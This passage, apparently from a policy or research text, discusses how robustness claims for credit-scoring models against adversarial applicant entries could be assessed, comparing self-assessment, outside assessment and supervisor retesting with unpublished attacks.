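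Self-assessment can also let weak evidence through when the provider is honest. A provider could report an inflated score in the technical documentation, like the transformer's in the credit-scoring experiments, believing that the model was very robust. An outside assessor with the right expertise would ask for attacks designed against the trained model, but one without it might accept the score, and the bank would have paid for an assessment that added little.

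Outside assessment of every credit model would be expensive, and there may not be enough qualified assessors. Outside assessment makes most sense for models used to decide many applications or whose scores many lenders share. If a credit agency's widely used model has a weakness, the same false entry might work at dozens of banks.

Standard-setters could also specify what lenders must report without setting a pass mark. A lender could state which entries an applicant can change, how much money or effort each change would take, and how the finished model performed against attacks designed for it. It could also report how many honest applicants were refused with and without adversarial training. Supervisors could then repeat the tests on a sample of models, using some unpublished attacks. A lender that verifies every applicant's income could still justify a different defence from one that verifies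 none, but it would have to report its test results.
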